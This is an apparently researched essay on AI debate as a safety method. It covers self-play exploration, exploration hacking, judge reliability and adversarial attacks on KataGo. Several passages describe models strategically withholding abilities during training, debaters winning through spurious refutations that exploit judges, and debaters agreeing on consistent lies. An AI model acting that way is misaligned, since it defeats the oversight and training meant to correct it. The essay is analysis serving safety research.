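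A more detailed experiment suggests that training changes a few important decisions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose success rate on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0 to 19.3 percent with training. They let the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Making the original model's most likely answers even more likely did not recover it. In 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4 percent, which fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that training discards some useful variety.

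If so few decisions account for most of the gain, training might only need to correct the one strange step in a refutation. But the trained model learned its different choices from sampled answers that earned a reward, and a step with a probability of 0.000001 would hardly ever appear in those samples.

All of these comparisons concern arguments much more common than 10<sup>−10</sup>. If a model fails a problem eight times, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,024 failures, it could still be as high as 0.3 percent. A problem "beyond the base model" may therefore be one that the model solves once in a few hundred attempts, and training may have made that rare success more frequent. The test problems also have known answers, and most resemble problems that people have often solved in writing. If training seldom extends a model's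 range even on these problems, self-play probably won't reach an unwritten refutation through ordinary sampling alone.

### Whether easier debates can lead to harder refutations

The main reply is that Bob doesn't have to sample the whole refutation by chance from the probabilities he had after pretraining. All his arguments come from the same weights, so winning an easier debate can make him more likely to take steps that a harder one requires. Self-play might put the easier debates first by itself, since the debates get harder as both debaters improve.

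The arithmetic supports this reply. If practice raises the probability of each of the five steps from 0.1 to 0.5, p increases more than 3,000-fold, from 0.00001 to about 0.03. The chance of finding the refutation in 64 samples then rises from 0.06 percent to 87 percent. So practice could well let Bob find a refutation that combines familiar steps, even if Bob has never produced it before.

Practice on easier debates helps much less with the strange step. If it made the other four steps certain and left that one at 0.000001, the chance of finding the refutation in 64 samples would still be only about 0.006 percent. Easier debates would have to reward the strange step itself, but a debater can often win them without it. Suppose Alice claims that a list of three numbers contains every three-digit number. Bob could refute her with Cantor's method, by changing the first digit of the first number,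 the second digit of the second and the third digit of the third. But he could also name any other three-digit number missing from the list, and the judge would accept that just as readily. Practising on this problem therefore does little to teach the method that the hard problem needs.

Cai and colleagues provide the best experimental support for training in stages. They sampled each training problem 256 times, sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared, and trained on ranges of difficulty that still offered some successes. They sorted the problems again after each of three rounds. Across five models, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The models trained in stages solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 times. They also failed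 38 cases that the starting models had solved, which left 350 unsolved in total.

But these models learned from a stronger model as well as from easier successes. In each round, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve and trained it on the stronger model's worked solutions to similar problems. They did this because reinforcement learning gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. For an unwritten refutation, there may be no teacher that can supply the missing step. Some starting scores were also surprisingly low for models of this kind. One model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, so finishing within the token limit may account for part of the gain, as it did in many of Yang's comparisons.

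Other results count against relying on shared weights. In the run by Yue and colleagues where pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell, gains on easier problems seem to have displaced rare solutions to harder ones. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved and gave it help with setting them up. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but the model did not do measurably better on new problems than it did with ordinary training. Reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had produced a correct solution to it. The run was small, and larger models may generalise better, but this is what one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already tries.

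### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make this problem part of their safety case. They want evidence that training has reached an approximate equilibrium over all possible strategies, not just over those close to what the debaters already do. A plateau in reward is not enough, because a debater that never samples the decisive refutation will also stop improving. They cite weak evidence that training could find the right equilibrium in a reasonable time. It comes from a result about games in which an algorithm can work from a complete table of moves, and they point out that debate is not such a game.

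This is why they ask for exploration guarantees. They call their focus on exploration hacking "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for supporting evidence blank. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines it as a model strategically altering its exploration during training to influence the outcome. Under the paper's formal definition, the model almost never produces the behaviour that developers want to reinforce, but it has a latent ability to do so that appears when someone slightly changes the prompt or the weights. Jang, Falck and colleagues found that models deliberately trained to underperform can keep an ability hidden during reinforcement learning.

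The condition about latent ability distinguishes withholding a refutation from never having had one. If no similar prompt or small change to the weights makes Bob produce the argument, he is not exploration hacking, but Alice's false answer still survives. The formal conditions do not fully capture intention, because Bob would meet both without any strategy if he overlooked a flaw only until someone rephrased the question. Jang and colleagues present their tests of latent ability as heuristics that could be improved.

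Buhl and colleagues list several possible checks, most of which are better at detecting deliberate withholding than ignorance. In one, best-of-n sampling, developers draw n arguments from a trusted model, which they believe is not withholding anything, and look at the one with the highest reward. If it beats the debater's argument, the debater is missing something. This could expose a debater that withholds a familiar flaw. But if the trusted model also gives the refutation a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup>, 10,000 samples have only a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The two models probably learned from much the same human text, so they may well neglect the same arguments. Buhl and colleagues propose the check only as a lower bound on how much a debater should be able to explore, so passing it would not show that no better argument exists.

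Another proposal is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If her reward did not drop much, that would count as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. But her reward would also hold steady if Bob never found the refutation, and a million more attempts at the same false answer would have a 0.01 percent chance of finding it. A third idea is to train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. It could learn from past discoveries, but it would have to extrapolate to a kind of argument it had no examples of. Experiments with models deliberately taught to withhold would help to show whether exploration hacking is likely, but would reveal little about a debater that is unaware of the refutation.

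The remaining proposals examine the model's internals, for instance to check whether some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward. These proposals are more promising for this problem because they do not obviously require anyone to sample the refutation first. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a guarantee will need new techniques of this kind.

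## Whether a judge's verdict can serve as a grounded reward

If Bob produces a refutation no human has written during training, the reward determines whether he becomes more likely to produce it again. In Go, the winner is decided by rules that the players can't influence, whereas in a debate the winner is decided by a judge whom both debaters are trying to influence.

### Rewards that argument can and cannot change

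A grounded reward depends on something the debaters cannot change by persuasion, such as the rules of a game or the output of a program. One test is to rewrite an argument in a more confident style without changing its content. This would not affect the score in Go, but it might well change a judge's verdict. Most sources of reward fall between these two. The table lists them roughly from hardest to easiest to influence.

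| Source of the reward | What decides it | How a debater could win it without being right |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | The final position and score | Almost no way, apart from bugs in the software |
| Proof checker | A program that tests every step against the rules of logic | Prove a formal statement that differs from the claim in dispute |
| Running code | What the program does on a set of tests | Write code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere |
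| Experiment | What happens in the world | Pick a favourable experiment, or dispute what the result means |
| Known answer | A match with a stored answer | Guess, or reach the answer by a bad method |
| Expert judge | A specialist's opinion | Exploit mistakes that specialists share |
| Model judge | A weaker model's output | Try wordings until one raises the model's approval |

Even running code can give the wrong reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) held debates about problems from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found that some of its tests did not match the written instructions. The tests were meant to settle the debates, but in those cases the arguments exposed errors in the tests.

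Checking a judge's verdict against a known answer does not check the debaters' reasons. If the stored answer shows that Alice is wrong, Bob earns the reward for any attack on her, even a bad one. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a similar problem with science questions. A model can find the right number by bisection, repeatedly halving a range that contains it, without doing any of the analysis the question was designed to test. Checking each step would not reveal this, because every step is correct. Model judges also disagree about such shortcuts. When three of them reviewed the same 300 solutions, two flagged about 26 percent and the third flagged 46 percent.

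A fully grounded reward for refutations would have to depend on a check of the refutation itself. That is possible when Bob can offer a number that breaks a claimed rule, an input that crashes a program, or a formal proof. In most other subjects, debate has to rely on a judge's verdict.

### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on verdicts goes as follows:

1. In debate, the reward is the judge's verdict.
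2. On questions beyond the judge's expertise, the verdict depends on which side sounds more plausible.
3. Training strengthens whatever wins.
4. Self-play on such questions therefore produces plausible refutations, whether or not they are true.

Irving and colleagues admitted that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds similar to training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest. But nobody has an independent definition of honesty to base this reward on, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded. Irving and colleagues instead kept the game adversarial, so that each debater would gain by exposing flaws in the other's arguments.

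### Evidence the debaters cannot fake

A verdict can be partly grounded if the judge sees some of the evidence. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which animal it shows before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and Bob says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they go on until they disagree about a single pixel, which she reveals. If Bob knew that Alice was lying about a pixel's colour, he could win by revealing it, so keeping his pixel back amounts to agreeing with her. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult, but they had only played the game informally.

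Quotations can serve the same purpose as pixels. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people judged arguments about texts they could not read. They chose the wrong answer in 12 percent of debates, compared with 22 percent of consultancies, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In 67 percent of the debates they judged wrongly, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly, and in 25 percent of them, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. So these judges were fairly reliable when they received good evidence.

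This is a good objection to the claim that the reward is only an opinion, but it works only when there is evidence to reveal. No pixel or quotation settles whether a research plan will succeed.

### Narrowing the dispute

The best reply to the sceptic is that a judge without the expertise to evaluate a whole argument may still be able to evaluate the leaf claim at the end of it. If Bob offers a refutation that sounds good but is wrong, Alice can refute it in turn. Bob answered Alice's passport objection this way in the vacation debate, and a judge who had stopped reading before his reply would have got the answer wrong.

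Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge mark answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. For three of five model pairs, the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 7 to 16 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. The improvement came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, often because the critic had given it something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. The critics seldom invented flaws, and most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong answers.

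The other two pairs showed no improvement. Their critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. In a sample of one judge's correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Narrowing a dispute helps little if the judge doesn't check the claim at the end of it. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell how general this pattern is.

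Human judges also benefit from debate, though they remain far from reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consulting a single adviser did not help. Their initial accuracy was below 50 percent partly because about half of them held a mistaken general belief about the topic. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

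The evidence on whether rebuttals defeat spurious refutations is thinner. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge during training, letting Alice answer Bob's critique raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues, however, found that rebuttals hardly affected verdicts in the pairs where debate helped. Judges who had read the rebuttals agreed with judges who had not in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This is only weak evidence against rebuttals, because the critics made few spurious objections to rebut. They had not been trained to win, and such training would probably produce more of these objections.

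### How often a spurious refutation gets the reward

The hardest premise to deny is that training strengthens whatever wins. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on a judge's verdicts without an opponent, and the judge accepted more of their answers while their accuracy stayed flat or fell. But in self-play the opponent also learns, so an objection that wins now may lose later. Whether this favours true refutations depends on how often Bob tries them.

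Take a false claim by Alice and two possible replies. Bob produces a true refutation with probability 0.00001, and the judge accepts it with probability 0.9. He produces a spurious one with probability 0.05, and the judge accepts it with probability 0.4. The number of rewards each receives is proportional to

*probability that Bob produces it × probability that the judge accepts it.*

For the true refutation this is 0.000009, and for the spurious one it is 0.02, about 2,200 times as much.

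| Source of the reward | True refutation accepted | Spurious refutation accepted | Rewards per million debates, true | Rewards per million debates, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without rebuttals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9 | 20,000 |
| Verdict when rebuttals defeat nine in ten spurious wins | 0.9 | 0.04 | 9 | 2,000 |
| Verdict when rebuttals defeat all but one in 2,200 | 0.9 | 0.00018 | 9 | 9 |
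| Proof checker | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The true refutation would receive more rewards only if Alice's rebuttals cut the spurious one's acceptance rate below about 0.00018. No human or model judge in these experiments came close to that reliability.

Methods such as GRPO strengthen a reply only if it does better than average, so Alice's task is easier than counting rewards makes it look. If Bob wins 30 percent of his debates, training starts to discourage the spurious refutation once the judge accepts it less than 30 percent of the time. Alice also gets plenty of practice against it, since Bob uses it in one debate out of twenty. Self-play could therefore plausibly get rid of common bad objections.

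Getting rid of some familiar objections would not produce the true refutation. Bob could move on to others, and Alice could learn to answer those too. Her answers might all be honest while her original claim remained false. With the proof checker, Bob would at least get no reward for bad objections, but he would still have to produce the true refutation before he could be rewarded for it.

The judge in this example is quite good, since it strongly prefers the true refutation. If training tried both replies often enough, the true one would win. Under a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, the best possible model multiplies the odds of the true refutation against the spurious one by *e*<sup>50</sup>, which easily overcomes the spurious one's head start of 5,000 to one. But Bob almost never tries the true refutation.

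If the judge accepted the true refutation only 30 percent of the time because it was unfamiliar, even unlimited sampling would favour the spurious one. Buhl and colleagues argue more generally that exploration guarantees are much more useful when the reward is trustworthy. More exploration may not improve the outcome if the reward is bad.

When Alice's claim is false, a judge who accepts a spurious refutation from Bob reaches the correct verdict for a bad reason. Records of who won would not show the mistake, but Bob would have learned a kind of objection that he could also use against true claims.

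### A proof the judge cannot read

Irving and colleagues use an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to ask whether a judge can check a leaf claim without understanding its words. Two debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says that the lemma follows easily from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute until it concerns four statements:

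1. A forgetful functor has the free functor from Set to Group as its left adjoint.
2. That forgetful functor is unique.
3. Any functor's left adjoint is unique.
4. The free functor in the first statement is unique.

If both debaters accept the first three statements and Alice denies the last, the judge can reject her objection as a spurious refutation without being able to read the proof or knowing what a functor is. The reasoning has the same form as "this is the key to the vault, there is only one vault, and each vault has only one key, so there is only one such key". Alice cannot then reject one earlier statement after another, because she began by claiming exactly where the first mistake was.

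Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy. They asked whether people are good at checking logic in words they do not understand, and whether a debater could slip in a statement with a hidden flaw. Their own four statements may contain such a flaw. Mathematicians call left adjoints unique only "up to isomorphism", which allows several versions with the same structure. If the last statement means there is exactly one free functor, it doesn't follow from the others. A judge who saw "unique" in three lines in a row would probably miss this.

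Buhl and colleagues describe the same danger in general terms. A debater could define a word differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the leaf claims might not notice. Letting debaters cross-examine each other about earlier statements can prevent this. The protocol in their safety case, prover-estimator debate, does not include cross-examination, though they hope later protocols will combine the two.

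In the category-theory example, the terms are unfamiliar to the judge, but mathematicians have already agreed on what they mean. An unwritten refutation may depend on a concept nobody has defined. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater would then have to convince the judge that the new way of reasoning is sound, which might be impossible. They are more hopeful about concepts a judge can apply by following rules than about informal ones.

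Even experts can reject a sound new concept. Leopold Kronecker, a leading mathematician of Cantor's time, opposed Cantor's work on infinite sets. If Kronecker had been the judge, Cantor's refutation might have lost. People come to accept new concepts, sometimes after learning them from machines, but the reward depends on what the judge accepts at the time of the debate.

### Mistakes that judges have in common

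A judge can fully understand a leaf claim and still misjudge it. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training. If tired judges accept true refutations 60 percent of the time and spurious ones 50 percent, a few hundred debates of each kind are enough to detect the difference. But if a shared bias reverses those rates, more debates will only train the debaters more reliably to prefer spurious refutations.

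Adding judges has the same limitation. If seven judges vote independently, the majority is right about 71 percent of the time when each judge is right 60 percent of the time, but only 29 percent when each is right 40 percent of the time. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, majority votes helped the human judges, whose group accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debates to 62.5 percent afterwards. When the judges were copies of a single model, increasing the panel from three to seven made no significant difference.

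Irving and colleagues were particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence of it in a model. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about each topic, it chose the correct statement 13.1 percent of the time before the debates and 8.1 percent afterwards. With a true general belief, it went from 91.4 to 93.4 percent. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more, raising its accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when it was given a false belief. A model told to adopt a belief may only be following instructions, so these figures might not reflect how it would treat its own beliefs.

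Human judges can be misled in similar ways. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) examined debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer. In 38 percent of them, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29 percent the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. Careful reading would catch the missed arguments but might not correct the false intuitions.

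Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring systematic errors with trial debates. In mathematics, developers could compare verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well in mathematics might do badly in other subjects. In subjects without known answers, developers could look for biases they already know about, but they would miss unknown ones. Another proposal is to let debaters block types of claims that people are likely to judge wrongly. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and they don't know how low the error rate would have to be.

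These errors may be especially common when no one has written the refutation. Many people may then believe the false claim, and both Bob and a model judge will have been trained on their writing. That training could both keep Bob from thinking of the refutation and make the judge less likely to accept it.

### True claims that are hard to break into steps

A model that has studied the results of thousands of experiments may correctly predict that a new one will fail, yet have no argument beyond its experience. Buhl and colleagues worry that some truths can be known only through such learned heuristics, especially in AI research, where it can be hard to defend a sense of which projects are promising. If Bob objects to Alice's research plan based on such a heuristic, she can ask for his reasons, and a judge may prefer her detailed plan to his unexplained doubt.

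A claim can also depend on many pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice cites ten surveys, each of which on its own would double the odds that her answer is right. If the surveys are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if all ten reuse the same set of interviews, the odds only double. The judge could check each survey and find that Alice had reported it correctly, so Bob would have to challenge how she combined them.

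Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. They also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. In the example, the claim that the surveys are independent would be a good leaf claim for Bob to attack, provided he thought to check where the interviews came from.

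### What self-play can add without outside information

Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the result. If the debaters and the judge know nothing about the result, training cannot make their answer right more than half the time. One side may become very persuasive, but its arguments will have no connection with how the coin landed.

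The best answer in that debate is that nobody can tell. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. If debaters could always win this way, debate would be useless, but developers would notice. It would be much harder for them to notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent could not show why.

Self-play can still work out consequences of what the debaters already know, and some may be new to everyone. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, even though nobody has worked most of them out. Cantor needed no new observations to show that every list of decimals leaves some out. Debaters can also connect claims that people have recorded separately. If one historian dated a manuscript to 1350 and another wrote that its paper came from a mill founded in 1400, Bob could be the first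 to point out that both cannot be right. Someone might have to examine the manuscript to find out which one is wrong.

A verdict gives the debaters some outside information, but mostly about the judge. A choice between two possible winners conveys at most one bit. If an expert judge knows something the debaters do not, they may gradually learn it from many verdicts, but they will also learn the expert's mistakes.

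If neither the debaters nor the judge know a fact about the world, someone has to observe or test it. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, one copy of the system can run experiments in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, before it reports its results. Bob could then refute a claim about how a training method behaves by running the method. In a subject where experiments take years or are too dangerous, he could only offer arguments.

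## Go and chess: self-play without human examples

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. It is the best evidence that self-play can discover things people have never written. Go was also the model for the 2018 debate proposal, but AlphaGo Zero had several advantages that a debater lacks. Later work showed that a very strong Go program trained by self-play could overlook an attack that a human expert can learn.

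In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points on the board, plus passing) and an estimate of who will win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that the network started with random weights, so its first games were random too. Besides the rules, the program's only built-in knowledge of Go was the shape and symmetry of the board, which were reflected in the design of the network and its training.

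Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation works through possible moves and replies, always choosing the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).*

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P(a) is the probability the network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led to it.

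The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network would choose by itself, so training pushes the network towards the search's choices. If the network gives a move a probability of 5 percent but 960 of the 1,600 simulations choose it, training pushes that probability towards 60 percent. Training also pushes the network's estimate of who will win towards the actual winner, which the rules determine. The next search starts from a better network and can improve on it again.

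The search could still neglect a good move. If the network gives a move a probability of one in a million, the second term is about 0.00004*c* after 1,600 simulations, and the search will probably never try the move. Silver and colleagues therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities for the program's next move, with a weight of one quarter. With their settings, most of the noise falls on roughly a dozen moves, which differ each time. If a neglected move receives a twelfth of the noise, its probability rises to about 2 percent and the second term can reach 0.8*c*, so the search is likely to examine it. Over millions of games, neglected moves get many such chances.

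### What it rediscovered and what it dropped

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design to predict the moves in human games. At first it played better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. The network trained on human games still predicted human moves more accurately, getting 54.3 percent right in professional games, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-taught network after three days.

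AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much that Go players already knew, including five common joseki, or standard sequences of moves in a corner. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also use. It later preferred a variation that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are series of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

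### How argument differs from Go

| Condition | Go | Argument in language |
|---|---|---|
| Choices at each step | At most 362 moves | Tens of thousands of tokens, with many steps in one statement |
| Final result | The rules determine a certain winner | A judge gives an opinion |
| Cost of practice | About 19 games a second in the three-day run | A judge has to read every debate |
| Evaluating an unfinished game | A network learns from the true winners of earlier games | A network can learn only from earlier verdicts, unless someone can check the answers |

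A single choice in Go is a complete move, which matters more than the number of choices. Go has far too many positions for AlphaGo Zero to examine more than a tiny fraction of them, but if noise favours a random point on the board, the result is usually a legal move that the search can test. A step in an argument might take ten tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, ten random tokens have about a one in 10<sup>47</sup> chance of producing a particular wording. Many wordings could express the same step, but nowhere near enough to make random noise useful.

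A debater could search among whole statements instead. It might write 362 possible replies and explore them as AlphaGo Zero explores moves. The search would be manageable, but every reply would be sampled from the debater's own probability distribution. A refutation with a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> would almost certainly be missing from the list, and searching the list more thoroughly would not find it.

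Search also needs a way to tell which positions are promising. AlphaGo Zero's larger version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 3,055 when it played the network's first choice and 5,185 when it searched. Search therefore added 2,130 points, on a scale where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75 percent of the time. It helped this much because the network had learned to evaluate positions from real wins and losses. A similar network for debate could learn to predict the judge's verdict from half a debate. This might guide a debater towards good arguments if the judge is reliable, but if the judge often accepts a certain spurious refutation, it would help the debater find that refutation sooner.

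Judging 4.9 million debates at ten minutes each would take people about 400 working years. A model judge would be much faster, but its mistakes would affect training.

### Why a debater cannot start at random

A Go program that starts with random play can learn from its first game because the game ends after at most 722 moves with a definite winner, whereas random text gives a judge nothing to compare. Even if some other reward got random debaters started, they might develop a private code that the judge could not read. The rules of Go determine what a move does, but the meaning of a word depends on how people use it, so a debater has to learn a human language to argue with a person. In practice, it learns one from human text.

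The closest equivalent in Go is therefore AlphaGo Master, which first learned from human games but still surpassed human level through self-play. It won 60 online games against top professionals without losing any, and Google DeepMind (2017) reported that it had also defeated Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

AlphaGo Master lost 89–11 to the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Training on human games may have held Master back, but the match does not isolate that effect because the two programs differed in other ways. Master used the same learning algorithm as Zero, but it also used hand-designed features and an older method that judged positions partly by playing fast simulated games to the end.

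This is some of the best evidence against the view that a debater must stay close to human text. But every win in Master's training was real, and its search could test moves that people seldom play. If a debater is trained only on verdicts, its wins may not be real, and it has no comparable way to try arguments that people neglect.

### A refutation that self-play missed

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In 2022 it was the strongest program available to the public, and many professionals had used it to analyse their games. Self-play rewards each side for exploiting the other's mistakes, so one might expect such a program to have few serious weaknesses. Researchers have proved that in idealised versions of self-play, the players converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

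In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could not see KataGo's weights, but its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore find moves that would work against KataGo even if most other players would punish them.

The adversary started out playing at random and would have lost almost every game against the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo that played without search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they matched it against a later version or let KataGo search more.

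The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, but only through a technicality. It got KataGo to pass while some of the adversary's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for that territory. After Wang and colleagues changed KataGo so that it could no longer pass too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

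Training against the patched version produced an attack based on encirclement. The adversary forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary encircles and then captures whole. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

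The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 percent when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on an expensive home computer, the unpatched KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games. More search helped KataGo, but every simulation still relied on a network that evaluated rings incorrectly.

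Training this adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is not a strong player in general.

KataGo's confident estimate resembles a false claim in a debate, and the encirclement resembles its refutation. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, even though KataGo had been in public use for years. The refutation was also easy enough for people to use. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games, then won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat almost anyone. Other people have since used similar attacks against several other strong Go programs.

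KataGo therefore missed a refutation even though its reward was certain and it had played a huge number of games. In self-play, both sides misjudged rings in the same way, so neither had much reason to build one as a trap or to avoid one. The attack also takes a long series of moves, many of which KataGo probably rates as weak. Random noise might make it try one, but it would be unlikely to play the rest.

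### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which an encirclement was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 version of KataGo using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it found a slightly different encirclement and won 47 percent of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

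In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they ran nine rounds of training an adversary against KataGo and then training KataGo against that adversary. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was causing the problem.

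| Defence | Later attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on encirclements, December 2023 version | Encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on encirclements, December 2023 version | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on encirclements, May 2024 version | Encirclement with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
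| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, found by a new adversary, exposed a different weakness that remained after KataGo's practice on encirclements. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

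The nine-round experiment is the most relevant to debate, because each side kept learning from the other's new strategies. After each round, KataGo could usually beat all the adversaries it had already faced. Then the next adversary changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it, and could often win again. People find these changes subtle and the attack no harder to stop. KataGo seems to have learned how to answer particular encirclements without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured.

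The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Finding new attacks also took far more computing power than defending against them, 18 times as much in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The latest version of KataGo they tested is from May 2024, so their results do not show how well newer versions would do.

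They suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may discourage exploration. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. Alice and Bob run the same risk in debate, especially if they share weights.

### Training a separate opponent in debate

Buhl and colleagues propose a similar approach for debate, in which Bob keeps training against a frozen Alice. The KataGo result makes this more promising, since an adversary with a fraction of KataGo's training found a flaw that KataGo had missed. Bob could also begin with early versions of Alice and use her model to predict her answers.

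The adversary had an advantage that Bob would lack, because it started at random, with no strong bias toward particular moves. Bob would start from human text, as Alice did, so he might share many of her blind spots even if the two were trained separately.

Bob's wins would also be harder to interpret. Once Wang and colleagues had stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary could win only by outplaying it. With a judge, Bob could beat a frozen Alice by finding a real flaw in her claim or by finding something that the judge wrongly accepts. Exploiting the judge may well be easier, as the passing trick was easier to find than the encirclement. The passing trick took about 20 days of training on a single V100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, while the encirclement took more than 2,200.

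The passing trick was also easy to recognise and block, but developers may not be able to recognise a misleading argument in a subject they don't understand. They may then have to choose between rewarding Bob for it and forbidding a type of argument that is sometimes correct.

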